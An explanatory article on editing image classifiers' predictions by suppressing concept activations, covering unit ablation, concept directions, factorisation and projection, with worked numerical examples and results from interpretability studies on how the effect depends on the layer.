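# Editing an image classifier's predictions by suppressing concept activations, and how the effect depends on the layer

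## What a concept edit changes inside an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "ski resort" or "mountain peak". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores through many layers, and some of the numbers in those layers rise and fall with concepts, which are properties people have words for, such as snow, fur, stripes or a water background. A concept edit suppresses a concept by lowering the numbers that go with it partway through the computation. The remaining layers then run on the altered numbers. Researchers use these edits to find out whether a network relies on a concept, and sometimes to stop it from relying on one, as when a classifier recognises water birds by the water behind them.

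The effect of suppressing a concept depends heavily on the layer. Suppressing "snow" at one layer can change the classifier's prediction, while a similar edit one layer earlier does not. Simple arithmetic is enough to produce this difference, but understanding it requires knowing what a layer outputs and what it means for part of that output to represent "snow".

### From pixels to class scores

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant. The sum usually goes through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter thus produces a grid with one number for each place in the image. This grid is called a channel (many papers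 say "unit"), and the layer's activations are a stack of these channels.

A layer with $D$ channels on an $H$ by $W$ spatial grid outputs $H \times W \times D$ numbers. It is often more convenient to group these numbers by position, as *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) does. Each spatial position $p$ then has a vector $x_p$ of $D$ numbers that describes the image patch around it. An edit can change one channel at every position or every channel at a few positions.

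After the last convolutional layer, many networks average each channel over all its positions. For each class, a final linear layer multiplies these averages by that class's weights and adds up the results. The sum is the class's logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities without changing the ranking of the classes.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, has no sliding filters. It cuts the image into square patches: a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 by 14, or 196, patches of 16 pixels a side. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and a learned position vector marks where the patch came from. One more vector, the class token, starts out the same for every image. In the "Base" size each token has 768 numbers, and twelve blocks update all 197 tokens in turn. A block has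 two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN (layer normalization) rescales each token's values. MSA (multi-head self-attention) gives each token a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, and the MLP, a small two-layer network, transforms each token separately. MSA and the MLP each add their result to the token's existing values, so what one block adds remains unless a later block cancels it.

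The classification head takes only the class token as input, so the patch tokens can't affect the logits after the last block. Removing all information about snow from the patch tokens at that point would not change the prediction. The same edit a few blocks earlier could change it, because attention can still carry the effect to the class token.

### Colours early, objects late

A position in the first layer of a convolutional network depends on a few neighbouring pixels, and each further layer widens the window. A window a few pixels across can hold a colour or a stripe but hardly a house. The order in which concepts appear therefore follows, more or less, from the design. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give counts for AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. Human raters looked at the image patches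 that activated each unit most, described what the patches had in common, and then checked one another's descriptions. The units with a confirmed description fell out as follows (material and part units left aside):

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
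| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Object units make up about 2% of the units in the first layer and 45% in the last. The change is gradual. Conv2 already has 22 object units, and the last layer still has a dozen colour units.

Nothing in a vision transformer enforces this order, since attention spans the whole image from the first block. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, looked for it in four transformers with the same twelve-block architecture but different pretraining. Colours dominated the first block (where 19 neurons in one model were labelled "green") and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were strongest in the early and middle blocks, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. ResNet50, a convolutional network included for comparison, showed much the same progression, with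 textures more prominent in the middle. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that building a complex concept may take several layers of nonlinear computation. Their counts cover only neurons whose label fitted better than the layer's average, about 310 to 330 out of 768 per block, so they leave out more than half of each block.

An early layer may therefore have no snow concept to suppress. It may instead have features such as "white" and "smooth", which the classifier also uses to recognize clouds, sheep and bathtubs.

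### How a unit or a direction gets its name

A unit that stands for snow must at least have high activation where there is snow and low activation elsewhere. Network Dissection, the method of Zhou and colleagues, measures this using Broden, a collection of images annotated, mostly pixel by pixel, to show where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For each unit, the method finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, enlarges its activation map to the size of the annotation, and marks every place above the threshold. It then divides the area where the marked region and the annotated concept overlap by the total area they cover together. If this ratio is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept, and the best-scoring concept becomes its label. The method labeled one unit in AlexNet's fifth layer "mountain snowy".

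A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, so a unit can be labeled "snow" even if it misses most of the snow or also responds to many other things. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% in its first, where they also agreed less with descriptions written by people. The labels are therefore least reliable in the early layers, where an edit passes through the most subsequent computation.

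Dorszewski and colleagues labeled neurons without annotated images by using CLIP-Dissect, which relies on CLIP, a model that maps pictures and words into a shared space. The method takes the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and chooses the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000 common English words.

A concept need not sit in a single unit, however. It may spread over many channels in fixed proportions, and then what stands for it is a concept direction: a vector $v$ in the layer's activation space. The inner product $v^\top x_p$ measures how much of the concept is present at position $p$, and a single unit is the special case where $v$ has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. The common way to find such a direction is to collect activations from images with and without snow and train a linear classifier, a linear probe, to tell them apart; the classifier's weights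 are the direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues go the other way, finding directions without labels and using annotated segmentations afterwards to name them. (The direction that best measures a concept can differ from the one along which activations move when more of the concept appears.)

Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, which keeps all the information but spreads it over new axes. The number of distinct concepts with their own detector fell by 80%, so single channels match nameable concepts far better than random directions do. But when they retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, against 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation. A network can apparently classify about as well when its concepts are spread across all the channels, so a channel labeled "snow" may not hold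 all of the network's information about snow.

A channel can also respond to the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (2026) tested this by taking the 100 images that activated a channel most and pasting a small patch into a corner of each. Some patches were chosen at random, and others for content that should lower the channel's activation. The effect was pronounced in the first and last blocks and notably smaller in between. If a snow channel also responds to the absence of people, zeroing it to suppress snow would also remove some of the signal that no people are present.

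### Five ways to lower a concept

A concept edit changes the activations at a layer $\ell$ of the network. The lower part of the network, $f_\ell$, turns the image $x$ into activations $h = f_\ell(x)$, and the upper part, $g_\ell$, turns $h$ into logits. The edit replaces $h$ with $h'$, so the logits become $g_\ell(h')$, while the weights stay the same. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) uses this split to correct mistakes in ordinary trained networks. In its introductory illustration, a network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter, and editing the concepts at an intermediate layer corrects the prediction.

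Most experiments build $h'$ in one of these ways:

- Set a channel to zero: $h'_k = 0$.
- Set it to its average over some reference set of images: $h'_k = \bar{h}_k$.
- Scale it down: $h'_k = \gamma h_k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.
- Subtract the component along a concept direction $v$ of length one: $h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$.
- Replace $h$ with a matched state, $h' = f_\ell(\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is a copy of the image without the concept. The swap can cover the whole layer or only the positions where the concept was.

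The choice among them can affect the result. Zero has a clear meaning for a channel immediately after a ReLU, because the channel is zero wherever its pattern is absent. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared replacing activations with zero and with their average in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that zeroing reduced performance significantly less. The case for zero is weaker in a transformer's tokens, whose values can be positive or negative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies language models, makes the general point that there is no inherent reason to treat zero as neutral.

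*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which also studies language models, favors replacing activations with averages rather than zeros because averages keep activations closer to their usual range. But averages remove only what varies across the reference set and preserve whatever is constant in it. If the reference set consists of ski slopes, replacing activations with their averages does not remove the snow.

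Scaling seems to be the least contentious of these edits. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), halving the activations of parts of a small CIFAR-10 network changed the outputs in much the same way as zeroing them. In the small model of colours in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025), all activations have length one, so subtracting a component shortens them and moves them into a region the model does not normally use. Replacing activations with a matched state avoids some of this trouble because the network itself produced the replacement. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) groups its layer-by-layer withdrawal of visual cues with experiments that copy an internal state from one run into another.

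Any of these edits also disturbs the network, whatever concept it targets. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) therefore examines how much effect any perturbation of the same size at the same place would have. Without that comparison, a changed prediction after suppressing snow is weak evidence that the snow concept was the reason.

### Evidence for a class

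At the last layer the effect of an edit is easy to work out in advance. The logit of class $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{ck} h_k + b_c,$$

so channel $k$ contributes its weight times its activation, $w_{ck} h_k$. If the product is positive, the channel is positive evidence for the class, and setting it to zero lowers the logit by exactly that amount. Zhou and colleagues used the product to explain single predictions, with a linear classifier trained on last-layer activations. For a photograph that the classifier labelled "gardening", the top units stood for person, arm, plate and potted plant. Another gardening photograph came out as "cutting vegetables", and one of the units responsible had taken the ground for a table.

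In earlier layers no single weight connects a channel to a class, because everything passes through further filters and ReLUs. The nearest equivalent is the gradient: how fast the logit rises per unit of increase in each activation. To first order,

$$s_c(h') - s_c(h) \approx \nabla_h s_c \cdot (h' - h),$$

or gradient times change. For a channel going to zero, the positive evidence is then gradient times activation. The estimate is good as long as the edit does not push some later ReLU past its kink, and large edits in early layers often will.

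### Suppressing snow at two neighbouring layers

Take an invented classifier whose last layer has three channels. For some photograph they read snow 1.5, mountain 1.0 and house 0.4. "Ski resort" has the weights 2, 1 and −0.5, and "mountain peak" has 1, 2 and −1. The logits are

$$\text{ski resort: } 3.0 + 1.0 - 0.2 = 3.8, \qquad \text{mountain peak: } 1.5 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 3.1,$$

and the answer is "ski resort". Snow is positive evidence for both classes, 3.0 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Zeroing it leaves 0.8 against 1.6, and the answer flips to "mountain peak".

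An edit flips the prediction if it lowers the snow channel enough to erase the 0.7 lead of "ski resort" over its rival. Each unit of snow adds one more to the score for "ski resort" than to its rival's, so the two classes tie when the channel falls from 1.5 to 0.8. Halving the channel to 0.75 is just enough to flip the prediction. Replacing it with 0.2, its average over photographs of every kind, would flip the prediction easily, but 1.4, its average over winter-sports pictures, would be too high.

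Now go back one layer. Suppose a channel for white texture, with activation $a = 1.2$, feeds both snow and mountain:

$$\text{snow} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 0.8 - 0.5), \qquad \text{mountain} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a + 0.4).$$

The remaining numbers are constants and contributions from other channels. With $a = 1.2$, the formulas give 1.5 for snow and 1.0 for mountain, as before. Setting $a$ to zero lowers snow to 0.3 and mountain to 0.4. The logits become 0.8 for "ski resort" and 0.7 for "mountain peak", so the classifier still predicts "ski resort".

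Both edits lower the logit of "ski resort" by 3.0. The late edit lowers the logit of "mountain peak" by 1.5, but the early edit lowers it by 2.4, because white texture also supported the mountain channel, on which "mountain peak" depends heavily. The gradients at the early layer match this result. The logit of "ski resort" rises by 2.5 per unit of $a$ and that of "mountain peak" by 2.0, so removing 1.2 units of white texture reduces the lead of "ski resort" by only 0.6, from 0.7 to 0.1. To flip the prediction from this layer, $a$ would have to go below −0.2, but no channel can be negative after ReLU.

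The gradient is exact here because neither ReLU reaches zero. If the other input to snow had been 0.3 instead of 0.8, snow would have fallen from 1.0 to zero, while the gradient predicts a fall of 1.2.

The early edit did not flip the answer because the favoured class and its rival drew on the same early channel. If the mountain channel had stayed at 1.0 regardless of $a$, zeroing the white texture would have left 1.4 against 1.9 and flipped the answer, so early edits are not inherently weak. Early layers carry general-purpose features like colour and texture, so classes probably share many of them, but the amount of sharing in a given network has to be measured.

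### Depth, place and class

"Where does the edit take effect?" can thus mean three different things, and experiments that appear to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

The depth of an edit, meaning the layer where it is applied, determines which concepts can be suppressed and how much later computation can spread the change, absorb it or restore what was removed. In the example, snow kept an activation of 0.3 after the early edit because another input still contributed to it.

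The place of an edit is the part of the image where it suppresses the concept. Suppose the snow channel is a map with 3.0 everywhere in its lower half and zero above, which averages to 1.5. Zeroing the lower half removes all the snow activation. Zeroing the left half leaves an average of 0.75, the same average as halving the whole channel. In deeper layers, positions no longer correspond neatly to parts of the image, because each one combines information from a wide area. In a transformer, information from a patch may also have spread to other patch tokens and the class token by then, and editing only the original patch's token would not remove it from those.

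An edit generally shifts many logits at once, and the answer depends on the differences between them. It may also cause collateral damage by altering concepts the experimenter did not mean to change, as when the mountain channel fell from 1.0 to 0.4 along with the white texture. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* lists the choice of metric (probability, logit difference or accuracy) among the decisions that studies often leave implicit. This choice matters in the snow example. With only the two classes considered, both edits lower the "ski resort" logit by 3.0, but the early edit lowers its probability from 67% to 52% and leaves the answer unchanged, while the late edit lowers it to 31% and changes the answer.

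## Removing the evidence for a class: named units and extracted concepts

A direct way to find out whether a classifier uses a concept is to switch off the channels that respond to it and count the new mistakes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The network has thirteen convolutional layers, named conv1_1 to conv5_3, followed by three fully connected layers, the last of which outputs the logits. They switched off channels in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, which outputs 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid.

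### Naming a unit by overlap

Bau and colleagues first named the units with a newer version of Network Dissection. The 2017 version compared each unit's activation map with regions that people had annotated, while the 2020 version used regions from a segmentation network, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, part or material. The method could therefore run on the kind of photographs the classifier takes as input, and it covered 1,825 concepts. As in 2017, each unit takes the name of the concept with the highest overlap ratio (shared area divided by total area), and a ratio below 0.04 doesn't count as a match. The 2020 version marks a unit's region using the top 1% of its activations instead of the top 0.5%.

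Even a very good unit will usually score low. Its marked region covers 1% of all positions by construction, so the ratio cannot exceed one fifth for a concept that covers 5% of positions, and cannot reach 0.04 for one that covers more than a quarter. The segmentation network also makes many errors (its mean overlap with human annotations is 23.4% for objects), which probably lowers the scores further.

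Unit 150's overlap with airplanes was only 9%, but a simple threshold on its peak activation separated the two airplane classes in ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The scene classifier had no airplane label to learn from, only labels for scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar" where airplanes are common.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 2017 version because even its showcase units overlapped with their concepts by at most 30%, and few units passed 4% even in the network with the most interpretable units. The cap explains some of this, but it doesn't make the unmatched units detectors. The paper also points out that overlap cannot show whether the network uses a unit for the concept it is named after. Testing that requires a removal experiment.

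Bau and colleagues dissected all thirteen convolutional layers and found that units matched more object classes towards the end. Between conv5_1 and conv5_3, the last layer, the number of object classes rose from 28 to 51 and the number of materials from 9 to 12, while the number of colours stayed at 8. The number of parts peaked at 25 in conv5_1 and fell to 22 in conv5_3.

### Switching off the units behind "ski resort"

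Bau and colleagues ranked the units for a class by forcing one unit at a time to output zero, without retraining, and recording how much accuracy for that class fell on the training photographs. They then removed sets of units in this order and measured the result on held-out photographs. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal reduced accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

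"Class accuracy" here is measured on a two-way test, ski resort or not, in which both groups count equally. A network that never predicts "ski resort" scores 50%, because it gets every ski resort wrong and every other scene right.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | "Ski resort" accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
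| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

With 20 of 512 units removed, the network almost never predicts "ski resort". If the two-way test checks whether "ski resort" is the top prediction, and false alarms are rare, the intact network recognised about 63% of the ski resorts and the edited one about 7%.

The last row of the table is a control. Switching off 492 units is almost certainly a bigger disturbance than switching off 20, but it lowered the class's accuracy by only 3.7 points, so general disturbance is a poor explanation for the large drop in the row above. The 20 remaining units still separate ski resorts from other scenes, although they barely distinguish the other scenes from one another. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average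 of 3.6 points.

Removing the 20 units also reduced accuracy on classes other than ski resort, although Bau and colleagues' description of overall accuracy as hardly affected is fair as an average. The validation set has 36,500 photographs, 100 per class, so a fall of 0.7 points means about 255 more mistakes. At most 100 of these can be ski resorts, so the other classes together must have lost at least 150 or so correct answers. The paper's results suggest that this happened because the units that matched a concept best tended to be important to many classes, as a snow detector presumably is for several kinds of winter scene.

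Most of the important units were positively correlated with their classes, which fits the idea that they supply positive evidence. Removing some of the least important units raised the accuracy for "ski resort", as one would expect if some of those units supported rival classes.

Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by how much removing them harmed recognition of the class, regardless of the concepts the units were named for. The edit therefore removes what "ski resort" depends on most in conv5_3. This includes snow, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the fall from 81.4% to 53.5% comes from suppressing snow alone.

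### One unit at a time

An earlier experiment comes closer to editing a single named concept. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from AlexNet and from ResNet18, a later convolutional network. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, they zeroed the weights of one conv5 unit that responded to beds. Accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%, and also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

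*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that how selectively a unit responds to one class is a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy, which raised doubts about whether selective units were worth studying. The 2018 ablation study helped settle the dispute. It confirmed the finding but showed that a unit's selectivity does predict the damage to individual classes when the unit is removed. Overall accuracy barely reflected that damage because it was averaged over hundreds of classes.

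Zhou and colleagues also compared removing units with removing random directions. They rotated the activations at random, zeroed one coordinate and rotated back. This hurt individual classes less than removing real units did, so the network does concentrate some class-specific information in individual units. When they removed units greedily, choosing at each step the one that hurt a given class most, removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

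### A concept spread over many units

The main objection to editing named units is that a single unit doesn't fully represent most concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used the same annotated images as the 2017 version of Network Dissection and, for each concept, trained a weighted combination of all the channels in a layer. They compared how well this combination and the single best channel located the concept in an image and detected whether an image contained it. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single channel in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

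| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting its presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi traced the cases where the single channel did better to concepts with very few training images and to very small objects, which are hard to learn to locate on the coarse grids of the later layers. This suggests that the trend in the first row does not come from concepts gathering into single channels towards the end of the network. The second row shows no such trend.

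For most kinds of concept, detection improved until around 50 of the 256 conv5 channels were used, though for scenes it stopped improving at about 15. Channels also responded to several concepts at once, such as one in conv5 that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Zeroing the best channel for a concept may therefore leave most of that concept in place and damage others that share the channel.

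The objection is limited because Fong and Vedaldi measured how well a newly trained detector can identify a concept from the channels, and the classifier's later layers may not use all of that information. But Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that generates pictures of churches, where they did choose units by name. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area of trees by 53.3%, so nearly half remained.

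### Extracting concepts by factorisation

If a concept is a fixed mixture of channels, one can try to recover the mixture from the activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, did so with non-negative matrix factorisation. They collect the images that the classifier assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, cut random crops from them, and run each crop through the network up to the chosen layer. Averaging each channel over its positions gives one activation vector per crop. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $H$, with $n$ crops and $D$ channels. The method then looks for two smaller matrices that minimise

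$$\tfrac12 \lVert H - UV^\top \rVert_F^2, \qquad U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0.$$

The $r$ columns of $V$ are concept directions, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to split activations into parts. Principal component analysis allows negative entries, so its components can cancel. Sparse autoencoders learn the decomposition with a small network. For a new image, $V$ stays fixed, and a least-squares fit finds the non-negative amounts $u_1, \dots, u_r$ that bring $\sum_i u_i v_i$ closest to the activation $h$.

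The method needs no annotated concepts. People name the concepts afterwards by looking at the image crops that contain the most of each one. For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants.

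### Evidence against a rival

The grass around a dog, or its fur, may raise the score of every dog breed. Such a concept is important to the logit of "beagle" without helping to tell a beagle from another hound. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore score each concept by its effect on the margin between a target class $a$ and a rival class $b$ (their term is "foil"):

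$$M_{a,b} = s_a - s_b.$$

In the snow example, the snow channel added 3.0 to "ski resort" and 1.5 to "mountain peak", so it added only 1.5 to the margin between them.

Visser and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and extracted ten concepts per class from the penultimate layer, whose activations feed directly into the logits. They scored concepts with integrated gradients, which raises all the concept amounts from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradient of the margin along the way. CRAFT used Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variance comes from randomly scaling a concept. These indices are never negative, so they cannot show which class a concept favours.

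At the penultimate layer the margin is linear in the activations, so the gradient is constant and the score reduces to

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i\,(w_a - w_b)^\top v_i,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights of the two classes. A positive score means that the concept favours the target, and a negative one that it favours the rival. The score also splits into the concept's effect on the target's logit and its effect on the rival's, which shows whether a small score comes from a weak concept or from two large effects that cancel.

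### Two ways to take a concept out

The first removal method follows CRAFT. It sets the concept's amount $u_i$ to zero, rebuilds the activation from the other concepts, and runs the last layer on the result. The second method projects the concept direction out of the original activation. To remove several concepts at once, it projects out the activation's component in the space their directions span.

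In an invented example with three channels, the concept directions are $v_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1, 1)$, and the activation is $h = (2.3, 2.7, 1.3)$. The best fit is two units of the first concept and one of the second, which gives a rebuilt activation of $(2, 3, 1)$. If $w_a - w_b = (1, 0, -0.5)$ and there is no constant term, the margin between classes $a$ and $b$ is 1.65 for the original activation and 1.5 for the rebuilt one.

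Deleting the first concept and rebuilding gives $(0, 1, 1)$, with a margin of −0.5. Projecting it out of the original gives $(-0.2, 0.2, 1.3)$, with a margin of −0.85. Both edits reverse the preference, but projection lowers the margin by 2.5 and rebuilding by 2.0. The two directions share the second channel, so projection also removes part of the second concept. It also makes one channel negative, which a ReLU would never output. Rebuilding avoids this, but it discards anything the concepts did not capture.

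That loss can be large. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, measured it at the last layer of three networks, over ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. For a ResNet50, the relative error of the rebuilt activations was 0.57 with non-negative factorisation, 0.54 with principal component analysis and 0.66 with K-means, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. For the small network MobileNetV2, the error with non-negative factorisation was 0.75. An error of 0.57 means, roughly, that the difference between the original and rebuilt activations is more than half as long as the original, even before any concept is removed. A fair comparison is therefore between the edited and unedited reconstructions, because the original activation differs from both.

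### Beagle against English foxhound

To produce a deletion curve, the experimenter ranks the concepts, removes them one at a time without restoring any, and records the output after each removal. With a good ranking, the logit for a single class falls quickly, but a margin between two classes can change direction. In the invented case, removing the first concept lowers the rebuilt margin from 1.5 to −0.5, and removing the second raises it to 0 because that concept favoured the rival class. In the opposite order, the margin rises to 2.0 before it falls to 0.

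Visser and colleagues drew such curves for beagles and English foxhounds, two breeds that the network often confuses. Removing concepts in order of their contrastive scores moved the margin in the direction their signs indicated, and the curve turned where the sequence passed from concepts that favoured one breed to concepts that favoured the other. A ranking by importance to "beagle" alone did not capture this pattern. Concept 2, one of the ten beagle concepts, had a strongly negative score, so it favoured the foxhound even though it came from images classified as beagles. Concept 9 was quite important to "beagle" in general but much less important to this distinction.

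Looking at the two logits separately suggests why the network confuses these breeds. Several important concepts raised both logits by a lot, so their effects mostly cancelled in the margin. When the rival was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of these concepts raised the beagle logit while barely raising, or even lowering, the ridgeback logit.

To test this more widely, Visser and colleagues used projection to remove two concepts chosen by the contrastive ranking for each of 202 class pairs. They measured how far the margin moved in the predicted direction, then subtracted the movement caused by removing either two random concepts or the two most important to the class alone. The contrastive ranking did better than both alternatives. Its advantage over the single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class, which a single-class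 ranking is not designed to find.

Part of this agreement is guaranteed by arithmetic. At the penultimate layer, the rebuilt margin is a constant plus the sum of the scores, so deleting a concept from the reconstruction subtracts exactly its score from the margin. Fel and colleagues proved more generally that, at this layer, integrated gradients and three other methods give the best possible deletion curve. Projection is slightly less constrained. When activations and concept directions are all non-negative, projecting out a single concept can never raise the margin if its score is positive, or lower it if its score is negative. The 202 pairs are best read as evidence that reconstruction error and overlap between concepts do not spoil the ranking. Visser and colleagues trust the order and signs of the scores more than their sizes.

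They also tested for side effects by comparing the change in the margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as all dogs against everything else. For beagle and foxhound, removing the top two concepts also shifted the broader contrast considerably, so the edit removed some general evidence for "dog" along with the evidence that separates the breeds. The less similar the rival was to the target, the more specific the effect was to the pair.

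### Which class gains, and at which layer

Bau and colleagues tested each class against all the others together, so their figures show that the network stopped recognising ski resorts but not which class it assigned them to instead. The 2018 ablation study reported that a few classes gained slightly in accuracy when a unit was removed, and that these classes had no meaningful connection to the unit. But a class gains accuracy only when the network recognises more of that class's own photographs, so "mountain peak" would not have gained even if the network had given that label to every ski resort it stopped recognising.

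Bau and colleagues did examine one change from the correct class to a specific wrong one. They used a standard attack to alter the pixels of a ski resort photograph imperceptibly until the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, although the photograph showed none of these. In this case, at least, the change to a very different class involved new evidence for that class as well as a loss of evidence for the original one.

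Contrastive scores measure how suppressing a concept changes the margin between the predicted class and a rival chosen in advance. If the beagle logit's margin over the foxhound logit falls, the foxhound gains on the beagle, even when both logits drop. The prediction may not change to "foxhound", however, because the margin may stay positive or a third breed may overtake both.

Neither experiment compared removals at different depths. Bau and colleagues removed units only in conv5_3, which is followed by three more layers, and Visser and colleagues removed concepts only in the penultimate layer. In their 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues did remove single units at three layers of AlexNet, and overall accuracy fell by less than 1% at each. They also found that training can move class-specific information from one layer to another. When they trained the network with half the conv5 channels switched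 off at random in each batch, single conv5 units became much less important to any one class, and single conv4 units became more important.

For extracted concepts, some evidence on depth comes from Fel, Boutin and colleagues, who compared four successive blocks of a ResNet50. They found that removing the top-ranked concepts lowered the class score more effectively towards the end of the network, averaged over eight ways of ranking them, and they recommend the last layer for this reason. A weaker result in an early block is hard to interpret. The ranking may be worse there, since gradients are noisier far from the output, or the class may depend on many early concepts at once.

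The last layer also has a drawback. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues argue that concepts of the same class merge in later layers so that the classes can be separated, and a late concept can therefore be a blend that nobody can name. They take the 10% of crops where a concept is strongest and factorise those crops' activations again at an earlier layer. When shown a crop, people preferred the resulting sub-concept to its parent about three times out of four. Concepts may therefore be easier to name at an earlier layer, although the effect of removing them is easier to predict at the last layer.

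## Projecting an unwanted concept out of a layer

Factorisation produces concepts that people then have to name. Someone who already knows which concept is unwanted can instead start from its name and look for its direction in the activations. A typical case is a skin-cancer classifier whose training photographs showed band-aids only beside benign lesions, so the network can learn to treat a band-aid as evidence against melanoma. The aim is then to remove information about the band-aid from the activations while keeping all the information about the lesion.

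### A direction learned from examples

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the usual tool for this, the concept activation vector, in 2018. It comes from a linear probe, trained here on images with and without band-aids. The probe scores each activation $h$ as $w^\top h + \beta$. The activations that score zero form a flat boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the concept activation vector $v$, a unit normal that points towards the band-aid side. Each layer has its own channels, so it needs its own vector.

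Kim and colleagues used $v$ to measure a network's sensitivity to the concept by computing how fast a class's logit changes as the activation moves along $v$, which is $\nabla_h s_c \cdot v$. If this is positive for "benign", slightly more of the band-aid concept would raise that logit. But training makes $v$ good only at measuring the concept. If a band-aid shifts the activation along a somewhat different direction, subtracting the component along $v$ leaves part of that shift in place.

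### Zero or the average

Subtracting the component along $v$, $h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$, sets it to zero in every image. But images without band-aids don't usually have a component of zero, so a common variant resets it to its average over concept-free images. If $\bar z$ is the mean activation of those images, then

$$h' = h - v\,v^\top (h - \bar z).$$

In an invented example, a layer has two channels that feed directly into the logits. The direction for the band-aid concept is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph with a band-aid has the activation $h = (2, 3.5)$, so its component along $v$ is 4. Photographs without a band-aid have an average component of 1.5 along $v$. The margin of "benign" over "melanoma" is $0.5h_1 + h_2 - 2$.

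| | Component along $v$ | Activation | Margin for "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | (2, 3.5) | 2.5 |
| Component set to zero | 0 | (−0.4, 0.3) | −1.9 |
| Component reset to the average | 1.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.25 |

Both edits change the prediction to "melanoma", but the first removes too much. It takes away even the band-aid evidence that an ordinary photograph without a band-aid would have, and it makes a channel negative.

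When the edit sits directly before the logits, its effect on any margin is easy to write down. With $w_a$ and $w_b$ the weights of the two classes, resetting changes the margin by

$$-\big((w_a - w_b)^\top v\big)\,\big(v^\top (h - \bar z)\big).$$

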